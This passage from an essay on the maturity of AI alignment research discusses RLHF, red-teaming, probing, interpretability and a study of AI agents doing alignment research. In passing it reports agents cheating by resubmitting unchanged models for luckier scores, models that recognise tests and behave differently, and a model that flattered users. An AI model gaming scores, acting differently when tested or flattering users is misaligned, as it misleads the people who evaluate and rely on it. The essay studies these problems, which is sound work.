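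This exercise meets the standard that the phrenologists' textbook failed. A student who thinks she has found the right component can switch it off and see whether the model gets worse at repeating the pattern, so she doesn't have to trust the teacher. But the exercise only covers how a small network does something harmless, and nobody can yet write an equally good one for finding out whether a large model is deceiving its users.

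### Three shared methods and the disputes about them

Alignment researchers do share a number of methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers from the model and choose the one they prefer. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, such that

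probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Finally, researchers adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

Researchers agree on how to train models on human preferences and that this makes models more helpful. They disagree about how far it makes models aligned, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users so readily that it affirmed some unhealthy behaviour. The company did not catch the problem in its tests before release.

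Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is also standard. The Consensus describes a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Failed attacks are much less conclusive than successful ones, which prove that a system can fail. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 randomly chosen conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. So the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a system can behave, and there is no accepted way to estimate the upper limit.

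Researchers use the third method, probing, to look for information inside the network. They might give a model many true and false sentences and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each sentence. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using only these numbers. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth.

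A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use this information, or if the probe has detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether its answers change, a technique the Atlas also covers. They still disagree about whether probes would detect that a model is lying, and whether probes work better than simpler methods such as reading what the model writes.

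In all three cases, researchers agree on how to use the method but not on what the result shows about a system's safety. This disagreement is more troubling than the similar one in quantum mechanics, because alignment researchers who disagree about what a probe shows may also disagree about what the model will do next. Physicists who disagree about the wavefunction still predict the same measurements.

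### Ten problems with agreed scores

Some alignment problems have an agreed measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used ten of them to test whether AI systems could do alignment research. They chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

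For each failure they picked a small language model and three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. They measured how much of the possible improvement a training method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57 percent.

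Five copies of an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes. The agents could see each other's scores, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, train on the benchmarks or noticeably damage the model's general abilities.

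For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The best methods mostly still worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

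The comparison with humans was far from even, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see how an idea had scored and revise it repeatedly, but the humans could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scores, each with some random error. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. The extra benchmark guards against this in comparisons between the agents' methods and the untrained model, but not in comparisons with the humans' ideas.

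A monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of these became the reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

Chen and colleagues first posted the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is a fairer description. The benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and the study didn't test whether the improvements last through a lot of further training. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others, so even a large improvement on one accepted test of deception may be weak evidence about deception in general.

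The study also gives a rough idea of how standard the field's methods are. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95 percent trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the dominant literature, and their explanation suggests that each problem has a usual published solution. However, the agents were copies of one model and read the same summary, so human researchers' methods may well vary more.

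Many alignment problems don't have scores of this kind. For example, no benchmark can directly measure whether people could supervise a system much more capable than themselves, because no such system is available to test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Mistakes could go unnoticed and leave people confident that a system is aligned when it isn't.

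Researchers can sometimes build a substitute that can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, with the weak model standing in for people. The agents did better than human researchers. But the score can't show whether a method that works with a weak model as supervisor would also work with a human, whose mistakes are different.

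### How new models date a textbook

Textbook authors in this field also have to keep up with new AI models. The Atlas's chapter on evaluations covers tests of how a model tends to behave when nobody is pushing it to misbehave. These tests assume that a model behaves much the same whether or not anyone is testing it. According to the Consensus, some of the most advanced models have recently become able to recognise tests and behave differently in them. When the research group Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo decided the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment.

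Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned model that can't recognise the test passes 30 percent of the time. The aligned model is about three times as likely to pass, so a pass is evidence of alignment. But if a misaligned model can recognise the test and also passes 95 percent of the time, a pass is no evidence of alignment. The textbook's instructions for running the test are still correct, but a student who follows them may draw the wrong conclusion.

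The list of topics seems to change more slowly than the findings. The 2026 edition of the Consensus kept the three broad areas of the 2025 edition (assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use) and promoted one topic, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, to a fourth area. This roughly fits the idea that alignment lacks a settled textbook partly because its subject keeps changing.

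Keeping the details current takes a lot of time. Grey and Segerie estimated that a proper update takes at least 20 hours per section, with three to five sections in a chapter. Updating all nine chapters once would therefore take at least 540 to 900 hours, or about three to five months of full-time work, and they had one full-time employee. They found it increasingly difficult to keep up with the literature and had started using AI to help.

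### How far machine learning's textbooks fill the gap

Alignment researchers can learn a lot from machine learning textbooks, which explain how to train a neural network, how reinforcement learning works and how to test a model on data it hasn't seen. Hendrycks gives 64 pages to this material, slightly more than to the safety of individual systems.

AI textbooks are gaining chapters on alignment to some extent, as one would expect if the older field were absorbing it. The 2020 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, long the standard introduction to AI, warns in its opening chapter about giving machines the wrong objective and has a later chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety. The current draft of Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* explains how to train language models on human preferences, and Nathan Lambert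 has written a book on that method. The parts of alignment that engineers use every day enter these books first. Students still need the specialist literature to study how to recognise a model that behaves well only during tests.

Machine-learning training also seems to let people contribute quickly. The 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They were chosen partly for having written such a paper, so they may have contributed sooner than most.

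It is less clear that such training teaches people to judge which ideas are good. On three of the seven failures, none of the humans' ideas both improved the safety score and left the model's general abilities intact. The test was harsh, because an idea that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero, and researchers normally get to revise their first attempt. But if alignment had settled knowledge about what works on these well-studied problems, we would expect people who had published on them to do better.

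## Whether alignment has a paradigm, and how far its researchers agree

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, but they mean at least three different things by it. Some mean that the field consists of competing schools, some that nobody can yet test the most important theories, and some that researchers haven't agreed on basic concepts.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" means to the people who say it

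People who complain about schools in alignment sometimes compare the field to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. A complexity theorist can usually read a new paper without knowing who wrote it. The paper will contain one of a few kinds of result, such as a faster algorithm or a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain speed, and she has been trained to see how each kind fits into the field. Readers of a new post on the Alignment Forum often had to look at the author's name first to learn which school the post came from and what assumptions lay behind it.

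Kuhn described optics before Newton in much the same way. The complaint probably fits experimental work less well than it used to. Readers can mostly follow work on a new probe, or on a new way to train a model on human preferences, without knowing the author, but they may still need to know the author's school of thought to understand why he thinks the work matters.

The complaint about evidence is that alignment researchers can't discard bad theories in the usual way. They care most about systems more capable than people, and two approaches that work equally well on today's models might not work equally well on those systems. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from today's models. An optimist thinks that whatever aligns a weaker system will align a stronger one, which would make alignment an ordinary experimental science. An extreme pessimist thinks researchers can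 learn nothing about stronger systems from success on weaker ones. Most researchers are somewhere in between, and their position strongly affects which results impress them.

A few years ago, people who made this complaint could add that nobody had seen the technology the field was worried about. That is less true now that researchers can study deception and sycophancy in real models, but they still have to guess how far their results will apply to the next, more capable models.

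In *Zoom In*, a 2020 article about what the parts of an image-recognition network do, Chris Olah and colleagues thought that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm fitted interpretability uncomfortably well. Researchers hadn't agreed on what they were studying, which methods to use or how to judge the results.

People who call alignment pre-paradigmatic disagree about what to do about it. Some think researchers should spend a lot of time explaining their assumptions to each other so that a shared view can form. Others reply that this misreads Kuhn, who wrote that a paradigm gains acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers already consider acute. They think a researcher should find out which problems the rival schools most want solved and use her own approach to solve one. This seems closer to what Kuhn meant. Franklin, for example, won over most of his rivals by explaining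 the Leyden jar rather than by getting them to understand his assumptions.

### The warning against choosing a paradigm early

Some who compared alignment with complexity theory also warned against trying to make the two fields more alike. They considered two ways to give alignment a single paradigm and thought both were bad.

One approach was to build the field around an abstract idea such as agency, in the hope that alignment would become easy once people fully understood that idea. But researchers working within a science's first paradigm often can't answer the questions that are considered fundamental in later ones, and moving from one paradigm to the next can take decades or longer. People who expect very capable AI systems soon therefore can't rely on this approach alone.

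The other was to fix the definition of the problem by settling which kind of AI system to worry about and what counts as good behaviour. Researchers could then make steady progress, but perhaps on the wrong problem. The critics preferred to study what AI systems will be like, study what we want from them, and look for solutions, all at the same time. Any proposed solution assumes some answer to the first two questions, so the critics asked authors to state the answers they had assumed.

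Others replied that nobody was trying to impose a paradigm on the field. They may have been right, and Kuhn thought a field couldn't get one by decree. But researchers can drift into working on a narrow version of a problem without anyone choosing it, because the narrow version has a benchmark and the wider problem doesn't.

In 2025 researchers were still writing a good deal about how to think about alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews 172 papers on giving AI systems human values, 128 from a search and 44 from the bibliographies of those papers. Since publication began in earnest around 2015, the literature has consisted largely of new techniques and what the review calls theory proposals, which are arguments for a particular way of thinking about value alignment. Kuhn would probably have taken the theory proposals as a sign that the field was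 at an early stage, though the review covers only one part of alignment, the part closest to philosophy.

### Sharkey's argument that interpretability always had a paradigm

The most detailed argument against the word "pre-paradigmatic" concerns mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp"). In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability at the company Goodfire, argues that the field has always had a paradigm because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of the mind using networks of simple units). He defines a paradigm as a distinct set of concepts, theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, then looks for each of these in the older fields.

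Interpretability researchers adopted the idea that networks represent things, and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Their methods also have close precedents in neuroscience. They search a dataset for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out in 1959 what a cat's neurons do by finding what made them fire. They also switch off part of a network to see what stops working, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning part of a brain. The standards for a good result are similar too. Neuroscientists found a neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later found one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

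Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or mini-paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained anything a human could understand, so finding anything understandable was a contribution. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, caused a crisis for this wave. Neuroscientists had known about such neurons for years, and Sharkey thinks interpretability researchers could have avoided the crisis by borrowing more from neuroscience.

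The second wave began in 2022 with a paper called *Toy Models of Superposition*. It studied the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once. Each neuron then has to take part in representing several features. To separate them, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which approximate the network's activations x as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

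x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction for a particular input. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which forces most of the strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each direction will then stand for one thing a person can recognise.

The penalty causes a problem called shrinkage. Suppose that only one direction, of length 1, is present and that its true strength is a. Training chooses f to minimise

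(a − f)² + λf,

and the answer is f = a − λ/2. If a is 1 and λ is 0.2, the autoencoder reports a strength of 0.9, so it always understates what it finds. In 2024 several teams proposed remedies, such as separating the decision about whether a direction is present from the estimate of its strength. This is a good example of a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. People could state it exactly, expected it to have a solution and could tell when they had one.

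Other problems have been harder. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of the features they are looking for. When they use a longer list of directions, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, so it's unclear which list shows what the network really contains. A general direction may also fail to respond where a more specific one responds instead. For example, a direction for "begins with S" might respond to most such words but not to one that has its own direction. Sharkey thinks these anomalies had pushed the second wave into a crisis by 2025, though he accepts that some researchers don't feel it and are still doing good work.

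As the next step, Sharkey proposes decomposing the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. The parts must add up to the original parameters and be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any given input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without affecting an answer about cooking. Because the parts must add up to the whole network, none can be missing, and there is a limit to how finely they can split. Sharkey says the method isn't yet reliable or scalable enough to show this in practice. He helped develop it, so he has some stake in the view that the field needs a new approach.

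Sharkey concedes that calling interpretability pre-paradigmatic could be quite valid if one sees it as part of machine learning instead of neuroscience. Its researchers have had to fight for recognition from the rest of machine learning, and are still trying to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices there. He thinks both perspectives are legitimate and the choice between them is fairly subjective.

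### Whether an inherited paradigm is enough

In his 1969 revision, Kuhn said that even competing schools have paradigms, so Sharkey's main claim is almost certainly true but less interesting than it sounds. It is more useful to ask whether the paradigm keeps supplying puzzles that people can solve.

The evidence on that question is mixed. Shrinkage was a solvable puzzle, but the definition of a feature doesn't seem to be one yet. Researchers also have trouble learning from failed predictions. Many of them expect networks to represent concepts as directions, but a failure to find a direction may mean that the data are poor, that the model hasn't learned the concept, or that the model represents it in some other way. The astrologers Kuhn described could explain their failures in similar ways. Interpretability researchers are much better off, since they can try again with new data or another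 model, but so far they have used the idea that concepts are directions more often to explain what they found than to predict it.

A mature parent field could also have helped interpretability. Kuhn exempted fields like biochemistry from the early stage because they formed from specialties that were already mature. But Sharkey says computational neuroscience, interpretability's parent field, "hasn't made a huge amount of progress" because brains are so hard to study. If he is right, interpretability has inherited concepts and methods from it but not much settled knowledge.

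In the comments on the post, TsviBT asked what word Sharkey would use instead of "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Adam Shai suspected that people who use the word usually mean that the field has no good paradigm, and asked whether the distinction should change what anyone works on. Sharkey replied that it probably shouldn't. Sharkey is right about the word, but TsviBT's question matters more for judging the field's maturity.

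Shai also copied part of the case for parameter decomposition and replaced "parameter" with "activation". The edited passage still read like an argument for a new paradigm, even though it now described what the second wave was already doing. Sharkey answered that he had never called his method a new paradigm, and that it naturally resembles the ideas it was meant to fix. The exchange shows how hard it is to say where one small paradigm ends and another begins. Someone who draws enough of these boundaries can find a paradigm and a crisis in almost any subfield.

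Signs of a crisis are ambiguous, because Kuhn thought that research in a crisis looks much like research before the first paradigm, except that the disagreement is narrower and better defined. By that standard, Sharkey's list of anomalies is decent evidence for his view that there is a crisis, because it is specific and most of it would make sense even to colleagues who disagree.

### A negative result and the turn to practical tests

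Sharkey thinks one result brought on the crisis. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a practical test of sparse autoencoders, which was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that the detector hadn't seen in training. Probes that used the autoencoder's directions did worse than ordinary linear probes, which use the network's activations directly. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

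The result is persuasive because the team compared sparse autoencoders with a simple method that worked well, and had good reason to want the autoencoders to succeed after working on them for a long time. However, the result came from one team and mainly concerned one kind of task. Sharkey describes the evidence on practical uses as mixed, and sparse autoencoders might still help researchers notice something unexpected even if they are worse than probes at finding what researchers already know to look for.

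In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, drew a more general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They proposed that researchers stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead pick problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and try simple methods first. Finding an interesting structure inside a network would have counted as progress in either of Sharkey's waves, but by this standard researchers also have to show that someone can use the finding.

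Requiring a comparison with simple methods should prevent some of the inflated claims that weak baselines have allowed elsewhere in machine learning. But critics worry that the new standard will crowd out attempts to understand networks. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and if researchers then have to beat methods that skip it, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

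Natural language autoencoders are a good example of what worries them. They use one language model to put another's activations into words, which could be very useful for monitoring. But the developers warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanation may describe things that aren't in the activation. The autoencoder could therefore produce an explanation saying that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't.

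Kuhn's history gives some support to the critics. Cavendish's measurement of gravity had little practical use when he made it, and a rule that every experiment must improve navigation or gunnery would have excluded it. But physicists knew from Newton's theory that the number was worth measuring. Interpretability researchers have no theory for predicting which structures will matter, so a practical test may be the best substitute.

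### One name for several problems

Interpretability is only one part of alignment, so even if it has a paradigm, the rest of the field may not share it. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) analysed the literature automatically and found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. This is closer to what Masterman called a field with too many paradigms than to a field with none.

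Some of these groups are working on different problems. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses three conceptions of alignment and notes that there are others. One, "social judiciousness", roughly covers the concerns of AI ethics. Another, "takeover avoidance", is about keeping AI systems from seizing control. A system that sorts job applications could be badly biased and still pose no danger of a takeover, so two researchers might disagree about whether it is aligned while agreeing on all the facts.

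AI safety and AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and the links between the two depended on a few authors.

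How striking this is depends on the size of each group. If p is the share of authors in one group, random pairing would keep

p² + (1 − p)²

of collaborations inside a group. That is 50 percent if the groups are equal and 82 percent if one of them has nine-tenths of the authors. Even a large excess over chance wouldn't show that the groups reject each other's findings. But safety and ethics researchers both say they study alignment, and they disagree about what it ought to mean, so the lack of contact probably makes that dispute last longer.

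*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that authors say exactly what they are aligning and how they measure success, and that conferences send papers from each subarea to reviewers who know it. The first recommendation would remove some false disagreements and has almost no downside. The second is riskier. Reviewers from one school would probably agree more often, but only because no outsiders were there to object, and anyone who later measured their agreement could mistake it for progress.

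### What researchers say when asked

Surveys could show how far alignment researchers agree, but the available ones are small and their questions differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how 111 AI experts, most of whom don't work on safety, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for three of the statements.

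| Statement | All who agree | Average, all | Average, safety researchers | Averages, two other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 and 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 and 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 and 1.86 |

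Safety researchers agreed strongly with the first statement and disagreed strongly with the second. They agree that the problem is important, but this is weak evidence of shared knowledge, because people who think the risks are overstated seldom choose to work on them.

The sample probably included very few safety researchers, too. Their three averages match 11/7, 33/7 and 15/7 to two decimal places, as we would expect if the group had seven members, or perhaps fourteen. With seven, one person changing an answer from 1 to 3 would raise the average by 0.29.

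The wording of the questions also matters. If every expert answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements, since 77 percent agreed with the first and 43 percent with the second. Someone can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and still worth worrying about. Headlines based on each question alone would give different impressions of what AI experts believe.

Agreement about which research to do is a separate matter. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists from industry, universities and civil society to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. The paper gives as its motivation considerable uncertainty about which directions would reduce risk the most for a given effort. The Singapore Consensus had listed research areas its contributors thought important but hadn't ranked them, and it's much easier to agree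 on a long list than on what to cut from it.

Ratings of this kind are useful to someone deciding what to fund, but an average can hide how much people disagree. An area averages 3 out of 5 if ten people all give it 3, but also if five give it 1 and five give it 5. Measuring agreement would require looking at the spread of ratings in each area. Even the spread would only show how far people agree about priorities, since two people can both rate interpretability as important and tractable while disagreeing about whether any existing method works.

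In a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, few of about 100 alignment researchers thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI systems become as generally capable as people. The respondents were volunteers, and much has changed since, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion in 2026. Even if nearly all researchers agreed that the problem is serious and that existing work won't solve it, they might still disagree about what to do instead.

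### Negative results in alignment papers

The positive-result rate is the hardest of the three signs to apply to alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to counting how openly alignment papers report failures. In a pilot study, Navaie checked each of ten papers for five practices, but didn't record the share of papers with positive results.

| Practice | Papers that had it |
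|---|---|
| Tests of worst-case or adversarial behaviour | 4 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |
| Explicit discussion of uncertainty or remaining risk | 9 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |

Ten papers are too few to say much about most of these. None had independent verification, but if they are typical of the field, the true rate could still be anything up to about 28 percent. The three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness had worst-case tests, which are the subject of such work. None of the papers on human feedback or interpretability had them. Navaie coded all ten alone and is preparing a larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

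Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on a set of stricter principles. All eight got 0 for full reporting, which includes reporting null and negative results and disclosing conflicts of interest. That seems harsh. One of the eight, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, has a section on limitations and reports that training on human feedback made the model worse at some standard language tests, which is a negative result by most definitions. Under the scoring rules, coders choose the lower score when in doubt, so a 0 may mean that a paper didn't document its practice in the required way, not that its authors hid anything.

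The article's account of independent verification is also inconsistent. The text describes scores as near zero in every group of papers, but in the table the only interpretability paper and the only robustness paper each scored 1, and the four papers on human feedback averaged 0.75. Under the scoring rules, a 1 can mean that a paper's own authors checked the work well but no outsiders did. A more careful reading is that many of the papers had good internal checks but none fully met the standard for independent ones.

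A proper count would first need a definition of a positive result, which is hard to give in this field. When red-teamers succeed in making a model misbehave, they confirm their hypothesis that it can, but the safety training they were testing has failed. A paper that looks for deception in a model and finds none reports a negative result, which is good news for the model's developer. The count would have to separate papers that propose a method from papers that look for a failure, because pressure to publish positive results would make methods look too good in the first group and might make models look too dangerous in the second.

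The count would also depend on which venues it included. Smith and colleagues published their results on sparse autoencoders as a progress update on the Alignment Forum, where a team doesn't need to persuade a referee that a failure is interesting. If other teams do the same, counting only conference papers would give too high a positive-result rate. Including forum posts would still miss failures that nobody wrote up, and a team at a large company that has reported one failure may have had many smaller ones that it never mentioned.
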